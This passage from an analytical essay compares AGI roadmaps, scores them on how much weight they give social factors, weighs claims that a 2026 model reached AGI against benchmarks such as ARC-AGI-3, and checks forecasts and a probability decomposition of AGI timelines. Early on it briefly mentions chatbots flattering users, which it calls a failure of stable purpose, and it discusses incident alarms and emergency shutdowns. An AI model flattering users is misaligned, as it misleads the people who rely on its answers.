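3. Control allocates resources and regulates what happens inside.
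4. Intelligence watches the outside world and plans how to adapt.
5. Policy maintains a purpose and balances present needs against future ones.

A model sits inside an agent, the agent inside a platform and the platform inside an institution, and each level needs all five functions. Fletcher and Khan think current AI is strong at operations and weak at the rest. They interpret a chatbot's flattery as a failure of the fifth function, because pleasing the user overrides any stable purpose. They interpret its confident falsehoods as poor communication between the third and fourth functions. These are analogies more than explanations. Engineers know what to change if they find that a training method rewards flattery, but not if they are told only that the system has "weak policy".

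Beer's model works better for the organisations around the AI. He wanted alarms that bypass ordinary reports when something threatens survival. Fletcher and Khan compare these to incident reports and emergency shutdowns, which may fail if a warning is late or commercially inconvenient. An outside inspector could test this by raising a false alarm and timing how long it takes to reach someone with the power to stop a model.

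Fletcher and Khan base their recommendations on this broad view of AI. They want public money for neglected research, such as work on how models reason internally, and independent evaluation of companies' claims. They say governments should count electricity, data, auditing and backup systems as part of national AI capacity, along with models. Where schools or public services depend on AI, Fletcher and Khan want access to be guaranteed, as it is for a public utility. They also urge governments and universities to preserve alternatives to current products.

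The case for independent evaluation is strong. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 but published no safety documentation until August. The case for treating AI as a utility depends more on a view of fairness, which the history of how chatbots arose can't prove or disprove.

### How software found five pathways

Raman and colleagues selected their literature with PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews. Researchers who follow it record how many publications their search found, how many they excluded at each stage and why. Readers can then retrace the selection, but this does not guarantee that the search was good. The abstract does not state how many papers the study used, which databases the researchers searched or what selection criteria they used.

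They then grouped the literature with BERTopic, a program that Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, built from three separate steps. A language model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second program groups the documents whose numbers are close together. Finally, a formula picks out the words that distinguish each group from the others:

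score = f × log(1 + A / F).

f is how often the word appears in the group, F is how often it appears in all groups, and A is the average number of words per group. In an invented example where A is 10,000, "neuron" appears 40 times in one group and 50 times overall, while "model" appears 60 times in that group and 600 times overall. With natural logarithms, "neuron" scores about 212 and "model" about 172, so the rarer word ranks first because it is more typical of that group.

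Researchers still make important choices. *Automatically detecting trends and open questions from mental health publications*, which used the same program, required at least 15 documents per topic. At that setting, 14 papers on chip export controls would be too few to form a topic, however important the controls were. The program lists each topic's words but doesn't name the topic, so the mental health researchers had a language model suggest titles. The choice of program also matters. *Mapping the Intellectual Landscape of Giftedness in Early Childhood* compared three topic models on the same literature and found that they produced different leading words and that BERTopic separated the themes most clearly.

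Raman and colleagues describe five pathways:

- Societal integration covers AGI's effects on society, public adoption and policy.
- Technological advancement covers applications, practical difficulties and operation at a larger scale.
- Explainability concerns whether people can understand and trust an AI's decisions.
- Cognitive and ethical considerations connect the design of AGI with accountability and its consequences for society.
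- Brain-inspired systems use models of the human brain to improve learning and reasoning.

Only the fifth describes a way to build AGI, and a developer could follow all five at once. An obstacle is technical if a discovery would remove it and social if a decision would. By that test, the second and fifth are mainly technical, the first is mainly social, and the third and fourth are mixed.

### Why a popular theme may not be a cause

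A topic model measures how much scholars write about a subject, not how much that subject affects the pace of AI research. Scholars can write about ethics without a data centre, while company researchers may keep their most important results secret. Microsoft's 2019 investment might appear in few papers because it was a single event, but it paid for much of what followed. Publications about AI and employment could double in a year without changing the speed of research.

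Many of the papers in a social theme may be about how AGI would affect society, rather than how society affects progress toward AGI. A study of how AGI would affect jobs is evidence about a social factor only if those effects in turn influence AGI's development, for example if job losses lead voters to demand a slowdown. A program that groups texts by meaning will probably put both kinds of study together, because they share most of their vocabulary. A systematic review can provide evidence about causes if the reviewers extract measured effects from each study and compare them, but grouping the texts omits that step.

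| Sense | Fletcher and Khan | Raman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Six of seven headings in the checklist; most pivotal decisions | One pathway mainly social, two mixed |
| Timing | Suggest that commercial success slowed AGI, with no estimate | No dates attached to the pathways |
| Gating | Capital comes closest, since OpenAI could not scale up on donations | No order or conditions among the pathways |
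| Endpoint | A system that institutions can govern and the public trusts | Responsible integration of AGI into society |

Fletcher and Khan come closer to showing that social factors change the path, because other people can look for evidence against a claim like "OpenAI needed revenue to raise capital". Their weakness is that they choose which events to examine. Raman and colleagues' method depends less on one historian's judgment and may turn up subjects that Fletcher and Khan overlooked. A researcher could treat Raman and colleagues' themes as possible causes to investigate. For explainability, the researcher could look for cases in which a developer delayed a model, or a customer refused to buy it, because nobody could explain its decisions.

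## Comparing the milestones, and testing one system against several of them

A milestone is useful only if people can tell when someone has reached it. The table lists the milestones of every roadmap described so far and who judges whether a system has reached them. It counts GoodAI's skills roadmap and race roadmap separately.

| Roadmap | Endpoint | Intermediate milestones | Assumed pathway | Dated? | Who decides |
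|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 workshop | Doing most of the tasks that people do for pay | Seven test scenarios | None agreed; the chart follows child development | No | Examiners in the school scenario, otherwise unstated |
| GoodAI, skills | Doing as many tasks as most people | Five stages of development | Learning skills gradually from a teacher | No | Unstated |
| GoodAI, race | A kind of society | AGI at company C1; a safety consortium | Competition or cooperation between developers | No | Unstated |
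| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | Superhuman coder, then superhuman AI researcher | AI research automation | Yes, by month | Its own authors, who grade it |
| OpenAI | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Research intern, then autonomous researcher | AI research automation | Yes | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Outperforming large groups of experts | Levels from "emerging" to "superhuman" | Four possible pathways | No | Researchers, by comparison with human scores |
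| *Plan A* | Superintelligence, once alignment is solved | A halt, a rising ceiling, expert-level AI | Controlled scaling, then alignment research by AI | Yes, by year | The American and Chinese governments |
| Fletcher and Khan | A system that institutions can govern and the public trusts | Past decisions, such as selling access to GPT-3 | Models combined with tools, oversight and organisations | Past events only | Independent evaluators, ideally |
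| Raman and colleagues | Responsible integration into society | None | Five research themes | No | Unstated |

Only three of the nine have dates for future milestones, and all three expect AI to do much of the research. OpenAI's "research intern" shows why the last column matters. The company had aimed to build one by September 2026, and it released GPT-6 Astra that month. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considered the model the intern he had wanted. So OpenAI met its target on time, but it also set the target, built the model and judged the result. "Research intern" has no standard definition that an outsider could apply.

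### Three obstacles to comparison

The endpoints differ so much that two roadmaps can use "AGI" for systems that are years apart, as Google DeepMind's and the AI Futures Project's do. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, thinks AGI is so poorly defined that there is no roadmap for reaching it and no reliable way to identify it. His criticism is too harsh on the roadmaps that do define their goal, but it is a fair objection to ranking roadmaps by date.

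Roadmaps also differ in how they measure progress. Brundage complained in 2015 that roadmaps for robotics and related fields used different metrics and divided the field into different parts, with no clear principle behind the division. He suggested speaking of several "states of the art", because a result on an ordinary computer and a result on the world's largest cluster show different things. He also wanted researchers to report how much people had helped, since a program that needs an expert to adjust it for each task represents less progress than one that scores the same unaided. The same word can also refer to different levels on different scales. "Superhuman" is the top level of Google DeepMind's scale, but *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the middle of three levels, between "embryonic" and "ultimate" AGI.

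A machine may also pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* uses the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. GoodAI tried to exclude such shortcuts with its rule that a machine must build on its earlier skills. Critics can make the opposite mistake by calling every success a shortcut, so that no test result could count against their view.

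### The claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought Astra qualified (Goldstuck, *AI is now superior to humans*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived and mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 of his company's chips. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, which he plainly does (Fortune, 2026). Marcus also has a reputation to protect, because he has argued for more than two decades that such claims are premature.

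Neither executive gave a definition or a test, so the AGI Society, which organises the field's research conference, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the evaluation separated direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. A gap in the comparison means that nobody has tested Astra on that ability, not that Astra failed.

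The AGI Society relied on earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Those models are probably enough. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations.

For the Lovelace test, the comparison also relies on earlier models. A machine passes this test by creating something that its designers can't account for through its design. The test suits hand-written programs better than neural networks. Designers can't explain in detail how a large network produces even a routine answer, so either almost everything passes or the test needs a new definition of "account for".

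Marcus proposed a harder test with Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2015 paper on measuring progress. They listed ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two (Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*). The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that some of the ten describe superintelligence. That seems right, because very few people could do eight of them.

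The AGI Society also had to decide which achievements to credit to Astra. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra gets credit only for formalising and verifying it. Brundage had made a similar point about automating jobs, arguing that one program that understands language and another that recognises objects are not equivalent to a worker who can do both.

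### Two scores on one test

The best direct evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based, game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. When the test appeared in March 2026, its designer François Chollet said the top models scored below 1%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the test as an early warning of AGI. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

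ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so it is fairer to compare scores within each row.

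| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapted setup, effort hardly matters. This suggests that Astra can work out the games fairly easily, and that its main problem in the standard setup is losing track of its earlier reasoning. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also improved with an adapted setup. Strands Agents, which develops software for running AI agents, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95% with its own setup. If the surrounding software can make that much difference to an older model, the adapted score is weaker evidence of what is special about Astra.

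The adapted setup is closer to the conditions human players have, because people remember what they have just tried. But the standard setup is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

At maximum effort in the adapted setup, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, but it compared less well on cost. The cheapest run in the adapted setup cost about $17,300. ARC Prize paid people $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,300 human attempts.

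ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It declined to call Astra AGI because the games in its test are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. It had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra's result. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the intelligence it would have to measure is general.

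### From puzzles to paid work

OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, and office tasks are better evidence of the ability to do that work than puzzles are. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business procedures, it scored 41.4%, more than twice its predecessor's 18.1%, but it still failed more often than it succeeded.

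Outside tests were less favorable. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor. Astra also fell in the ranking for a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that OpenAI changed its published rate of false statements for Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and later back to 4.2%.

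Live Science also reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning across long documents. A record score on unfamiliar puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee progress on routine work. But these tests compare Astra with other models, not with people doing the same job.

### Where the 2009 scenarios stand

The seven scenarios from the Knoxville workshop are a useful check because they were chosen long before anyone was selling language models.

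| Scenario | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Close. AI has mastered ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, but these are turn-based, and the workshop wanted many kinds of game |
| Preschool learning | Apparently untested as a whole |
| Scene and story comprehension | Partly met. Feng and colleagues describe models that interpret video and generate pictures |
| Reading comprehension | Almost certainly met, since models pass much harder exams |
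| School learning | Exams passed, but the year in class with human students is untested |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Not met by Astra, which has no body |
| Nilsson's employment test | Not met for most paid tasks |

A system can meet part of the school learning milestone without meeting the rest. Goertzel later proposed a university version, in which a robot enrols, takes the same classes as everyone else and earns a degree. Language models can now pass degree-level exams without attending a class, but exams don't measure how a machine gets on with its classmates, which the 2009 version would also have assessed.

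The coffee test is Astra's clearest gap. Astra might well handle the conversation at the door and plan the search for the kitchen, but it would need a robot to open the cupboards. There seems to be no published account of any robot passing the full 2009 version in a stranger's home, and making coffee in a kitchen prepared by the robot's engineers wouldn't count. If engineers connected Astra to a capable robot and it succeeded, the combined system would have passed, not Astra alone. The failure is irrelevant if AGI is defined by cognitive tasks, but serious if the goal is most paid work, which includes plumbing and nursing.

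Passing exams before making coffee is also the reverse of the order that the workshop's deep-learning researchers often assumed. Deep learning went on to produce fluent language first, so the group was probably wise not to set an order for the milestones.

People use the name "employment test" for two different standards. One requires a machine to do a single economically important job as well as a human. Astra may already meet this standard. Latent Space, which had early access, called Astra one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers, though Astra's weaker results in customer support suggest that employers would judge it differently for different jobs. The workshop's standard requires a machine to do most of the tasks that people do for pay, and a model that fails at more than half of a set of office procedures has not met it.

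### Which verdicts depend on the definition

| Definition of AGI | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|
| An agent that creates a briefly successful billion-dollar app (Huang, earlier in 2026) | Yes, according to Huang, and so did older systems |
| "Competent" AGI that works in one domain under close supervision (Forrester) | Yes, according to Forrester |
| "Competent" AGI that matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks (Google DeepMind) | Unclear, because nobody has tested some of the abilities |
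| Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Not shown |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown |
| At least eight of ten demanding tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No, by Marcus's estimate |
| Beating the best experts at virtually everything (AI Futures Project) | No |

The two clear "yes" verdicts come from definitions that require little generality. Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Forrester's "competent" stage is confined to a specific domain, while the Google DeepMind level of the same name covers most cognitive work, so a reader who saw only the label could confuse the two standards.

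The other verdicts are harder to change. Any definition that requires reliable work across most occupations gives "no" or "not shown", whether OpenAI or one of its critics wrote it. OpenAI and its critics also accept nearly all the measurements. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit models of the games' rules, but thought the main unknown was how robust this ability is.

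Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims to have achieved AGI depend on weakening the term, which originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Their criticism applies fully to Huang's app, but less to ARC-AGI-3 than to most benchmarks, because its games are supposed to be unfamiliar.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

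Disputes about definitions matter less when forecasters commit to numbers. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, about where several measures would stand at the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents were not a sceptical group, since half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

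| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Result divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 1.32 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 1.21 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.90 |
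| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 0.31 |

The forecasts for research problems and mathematics were almost exact. The worst benchmark forecast was for cybersecurity, partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing alarming scores. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who is right about AGI.

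Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Most correctly expected increases for cybersecurity and for models' autonomy. They gave only a 30% chance to an increase for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but that rating rose too. The question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category during the year. This can happen whenever the organization being forecast also controls the measure.

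The largest errors concerned money and public opinion. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, which explains some, but not most, of the revenue error. Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The ratios exaggerate the contrast with the benchmarks, because test scores are capped at 100% and revenue has no cap.

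Respondents underestimated the income that helps to pay for more chips and researchers, and overestimated the public concern that might lead politicians to slow AI down. *AI 2027* also predicted more public attention than AI received. Someone who made both mistakes would expect society to hold AI back more than it did, but two social measures over one year are a small sample.

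## How to measure the weight a roadmap gives to social factors

The forecasters of 2025 made their largest errors about money and public opinion. Such errors matter more the more a forecast relies on social factors, but few roadmaps let readers calculate that reliance. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Sanders and Allyn-Feuer, 2023) does, by multiplying ten probabilities. It predates most of the progress that earlier sections describe, so its structure is now more useful than its conclusion.

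### Ten probabilities and their shares

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all human work for no more than it costs to have humans do it, a definition they took from the foundation Open Philanthropy. They estimate the chance that technology and industry will be ready by 2043, and then the chance that nothing derails progress.

| Condition | Probability | Share of the total |
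|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 0.60 | 9.2% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 0.40 | 16.6% |
| One human's work costs AGI less than $25 an hour | 0.16 | 33.2% |
| Cheap, good robots are widely available | 0.60 | 9.2% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 0.46 | 14.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 0.70 | 6.5% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 0.90 | 1.9% |
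| No derailment by war | 0.70 | 6.5% |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 0.90 | 1.9% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 0.95 | 0.9% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 0.011 and the last five to about 0.38. Together they give

0.011 × 0.38 ≈ 0.4%.

The shares in the last column are this comparison's own calculation, not Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's. They use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

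share = ln(1/p) / sum of ln(1/p) over all ten conditions.

For war, ln(1/0.7) is 0.36 and the sum is 5.52, so the share is 6.5%. A condition's share is zero if it is certain to hold, and grows as it becomes less likely.

If all five derailments count as social, social factors account for about 18% of the total. Expanding chips and power requires investors and building permits as well as engineering, and counting it as social too raises the figure to 32%. Regulation, the only entry directly about governance, accounts for 6.5%. But the five derailments are half of the ten entries, so coverage is 50%, and two of the four senses of weight give different results for the same forecast.

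Logarithmic shares don't depend on the order of the calculation, as long as the ten probabilities stay the same. Percentage points are more familiar, but they do depend on the order. If the five social risks come first, they cut the chance from 100% to 38%, a loss of 62 points. If the technical steps come first, they leave a 1.1% chance, and the social risks then remove less than one point.

### The critics and the replies

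Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum said the estimate was an example of what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which listing enough conditions makes almost anything look unlikely. Even ten conditions at 90% each multiply to 35%. One of Yudkowsky's examples was the forecaster Nate Silver's six-stage analysis of Donald Trump's chances, which proved badly wrong. Another reader thought two examples were too few to establish a fallacy. Businesses often estimate sales by multiplying the success rates of the steps towards a purchase, and this reader thought they did much better that way than with a single guess.

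The multiplication is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer said they had assumed this, and that their 46% for chips and power would otherwise have been much lower. But one critic found places where they seemed to have forgotten to. For example, their figure for war depends heavily on Taiwan, where chip production is concentrated, but the earlier steps already include a massive expansion of chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer called this a great criticism. Raising their figure for war from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the final probability only from 0.40% to 0.51%, but would lower the social share from 18% to 14%.

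A commenter called Paul thought that factors such as war should be added rather than multiplied, because a war would make AGI harder to build by 2043 but wouldn't rule it out, and good luck elsewhere could make up for it. If five independent quantities each have a 50% chance of being above average, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if they follow bell curves and only their sum matters, the sum has a 50% chance of being above average.

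Sanders and Allyn-Feuer replied that they were multiplying conditional probabilities, and that 0.7 was the chance that war would not delay AGI beyond 2043, rather than the chance of peace. This clarifies the number but doesn't fully answer Paul, who pointed out that conditional probabilities have the same problem. For example, better algorithms might make a massive expansion of chip production unnecessary. For factors like these, years of delay are probably a better unit than shares of a product.

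The list also has no entry for social factors that speed up AI. One critic suggested three events that could put AGI back on schedule: an international race, an economic boom that pours money into AI, and an expensive early AGI that makes the breakthroughs needed for a cheaper one. Giving each a 5% chance raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. Without the two social events, the race and the boom, the estimate would be about 5%.

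The 5% figures were only illustrative, and the critic admitted that it would be hard for a world decades behind schedule to catch up. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers. Social factors can only prevent AGI on the original list, but two of them account for most of the probability of AGI on the longer one.

### Why the shares can change when the facts don't

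Rearranging a list of conditional probabilities can change its shares. As an invented example, suppose that a breakthrough in algorithms and a surge in investment each have a 50% chance, and that either would raise the chance of the other to 80%. The chance of both is

0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

in either order. If the breakthrough comes first on the list, it enters as 0.5 and gets 76% of the total, while investment enters as 0.8 and gets 24%. If investment comes first, the shares swap. So when technical and social success tend to go together, a forecast that lists its technical steps first makes social factors look less important.

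The deadline matters even more. Suppose that moving it from 2043 to 2100 raised the joint probability of the five technical steps from 1% to 50% and left the other five figures unchanged. The social share would rise from 18% to 58%, although neither war nor regulation had become more likely. In reality the social figures would change too, because a longer period allows for more wars but also gives AI developers more time to recover from them. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer thought derailment fairly likely, partly because they expected that if AGI came by 2043, it would come with little time to spare.

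Faster research would have a similar effect. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer thought their biggest disagreement with Paul was about how quickly AI would improve itself. Someone who expects AI research to be automated rapidly will give the technical steps higher probabilities, so social obstacles will make up a larger share of the remaining doubt. A large social share can therefore reflect confidence in the technology rather than worry about politics.

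### Measuring delay in years

To measure how much a social factor affects timing, a forecaster changes that factor, holds everything else fixed and sees how far the forecast date of AGI moves. The result depends on which summary statistic the forecaster uses for the date. In an invented example, AGI would arrive at the start of 2038 if nothing delayed it.

| | War | Slow building permits |
|---|---|---|
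| Chance of the delay | 5% | 80% |
| Length of the delay | 10 years | 1 year |
| Average delay | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |
| Change in the median date | None | 1 year |
| Chance that it makes AGI miss the start of 2043 | 5% | None |

The permits matter more when measured by average or median delay, because their short delay is more likely than the war's long one. With the current due date, only the war could make AGI miss the deadline. If AGI were otherwise due in mid-2042, the permits would have an 80% chance of making it miss the deadline.

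*Plan A* shows the same problem with real estimates. The deal it proposes would delay superintelligence by ten years, but the AI Futures Project gives only a 5–20% chance that governments adopt something like it. The average delay is therefore between six months and two years. Ten years is the right figure for a government deciding whether to sign, while the average is more useful to someone forecasting today when superintelligence will arrive. Neither figure shows how long the final stretch of development takes. Gold quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, as wanting that stretch to last "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

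The AI Futures Project's forecasts also allow a rough comparison of social and technical changes. The simple coding-uplift model from Lifland and colleagues uses three numbers, none of them about money or law, but a funding cut could slow the growth in how much AI helps programmers. If that uplift doubled every six months instead of every five, the Automated Coder would arrive about four months later.

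Uncertainty about the technology moves the date further. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2 but treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, the gain would need almost nine doublings instead of just over four, and the Automated Coder would arrive nearly two years later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Slower growth in computing power and staff added only six months to a year to a later stage of the forecast. These examples suggest that technical assumptions affect the group's dates more than social ones do, though a halt in investment would be a much harsher test than a slowdown.

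### Counting entries and testing gates

Measuring coverage requires a unit to count, such as chapters, goals or entries in a list. It is best to use a unit the roadmap already contains, because a critic who invents the categories can produce almost any percentage. Fletcher and Khan list 17 candidate "nodes", or turning points, in their speculations about the path to AGI. Classified by what would remove the obstacle, 13 are social, including copyright lawsuits, government purchasing standards and insurers' reluctance to cover AI. Three are mixed, and only one, the coordination of AI agents and tools, is mainly technical. Counting each mixed entry as half gives a social share of 85%. That is almost the same as the share in their checklist, where six of the seven headings are social, but it is better evidence because the researchers chose these entries themselves.

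Even a careful count says little about influence. With one plainly social bottleneck out of seven, *From AGI to ASI* has a coverage of only 14%. But in its estimate of how fast effective compute grows, spending's logarithmic share is

ln 2.5 / ln 11.25 ≈ 38%.

How strongly a condition gates progress depends on what happens when it isn't met. Fletcher and Khan describe two company safety policies that look alike. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a gate because it sets capability thresholds in advance and requires safeguards before the company releases a model that reaches one. By their account, Google's Frontier Safety Framework measures similar risks but doesn't require the company to hold a model back, so it is closer to a record than a gate. However, no outside body can make Anthropic follow its policy, so the company could waive its own requirements if waiting became expensive.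 A treaty that either government can enforce is a stronger gate.

The weight a roadmap gives to social factors is easiest to test in its endpoint. The endpoint is at least partly social if the same machine could count as AGI in one country but not in another.

### The nine roadmaps scored

The scores below run from 0 to 3:

- Coverage is 0 for almost nothing, 1 for up to a third of the roadmap, 2 for up to two thirds and 3 for more. Mixed entries count as half.
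- Timing is 0 if social factors don't move the date, 1 if they move it by up to a year or by an unstated amount, 2 for up to five years and 3 for more.
- Gating is 0 if no step waits for a social condition, and 1 if the condition is only a possibility or affects only what kind of AI arrives. It is 2 if some steps must wait and 3 if nearly all must.
- Endpoint is 0 for ability alone, 1 for mostly ability, 2 for a mixture and 3 for a mainly social goal.

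A dash means that the roadmap gives no basis for a score, which is different from a score of zero.

| Roadmap | Coverage | Timing | Gating | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 workshop | 0: no funders, companies or laws on the chart | –: no dates | 0: no milestone waits for a social condition | 1: ability, but at work people pay for |
| GoodAI, skills | 1: one part of three | –: no dates | 0: skills wait only for other skills | 0: doing as many tasks as most people |
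| GoodAI, race | 3: nearly everything | 1: rivalry hastens release by an unstated amount | 1: a consortium makes AGI safe, but AGI can arrive without one | 3: a kind of society |
| *AI 2027* | 2: at least five of 14 chapters | 1: slower growth in computing power and staff adds up to a year | 1: a vote decides who controls superintelligence | 0: superintelligence |
| OpenAI | 2: two of three goals | –: one date and no alternative | 1: proposed limits that depend on developers' agreement | 1: ability, but at economically valuable work |
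| Google DeepMind | 1: one or two of seven bottlenecks | 2: flat spending adds about 1.7 years to a thousandfold increase | 1: possible legal gates, none of them proposed | 0: ability alone |
| *Plan A* | 3: mostly treaty terms, inspection and economic policy | 3: ten years | 3: governments must agree to nearly every step | 1: superintelligence, with power widely spread |
| Fletcher and Khan | 3: 13 of 17 nodes, plus three mixed | 1: commercial success slowed AGI by an unstated amount | 2: OpenAI could not scale up without investors | 2: a system that works and keeps the public's trust |
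| Raman and colleagues | 2: one of five themes, plus two mixed | –: no dates | 0: no order or conditions among the themes | 3: responsible integration into society |

The ranking differs by column. Google DeepMind scores below *AI 2027* for coverage but above it for timing, because Google DeepMind treats spending growth as a separate number. Raman and colleagues get the highest score for endpoint and the lowest for gating. *Plan A* has the top score in three columns, but its endpoint is mostly technical because the loss of most paid work in its scenario is a consequence of the plan, not a condition for reaching its goal.

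Some scores could easily have been different. *AI 2027* would fall to 1 for coverage if one fewer chapter counted as social. A reader who shared FutureSearch's doubts about commercial distractions and government friction would probably raise its timing score. *Plan A* would get 1 or 2 for timing if the score used the average delay. The coverage scores for *Plan A* and GoodAI's race roadmap are based on judgement rather than a count.

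Adding up each row would be misleading. GoodAI's race roadmap and Fletcher and Khan's study would both total 8, although the first gets most of its points for describing possible societies and the second for explaining how companies found money and customers. For a legislator who wants to know whether a law could delay AGI, only the timing and gating scores are relevant. *Plan A* scores 6 out of 6 on these, and GoodAI's race roadmap scores 2.

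## Evidence that money, law and politics change the pace

The timing scores reflect what each roadmap's authors believe, which could be wrong. Nobody can rerun 2026 with half the investment or without American chip controls, so most of the evidence is indirect. In the table, an effect counts as measured if researchers have compared cases with more and less of the factor. It is an informed estimate if people with good data or inside knowledge have put a number on it, and plausible if there is a mechanism but no number.

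| Factor | Grade | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in computing power | Measured for performance, estimated for dates | Capability, and how many people can use it |
| American chip controls | Informed estimate | Chinese capability; earlier controls mainly affected use |
| Safeguards against copying from American models | Informed estimate | Chinese capability |
| Local and state limits on data centres | Informed estimate | Where companies build, and slightly how fast |
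| Pauses by AI companies | Length known, effect merely plausible | Capability, by weeks |
| The NSA's request about cryptography | Merely plausible | One field of research |

A policy that limits the use of AI models doesn't necessarily slow progress in their capabilities. In 2026 the American government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July. The order immediately restricted use of the models, but it didn't require Anthropic to stop developing stronger ones.

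### What money buys

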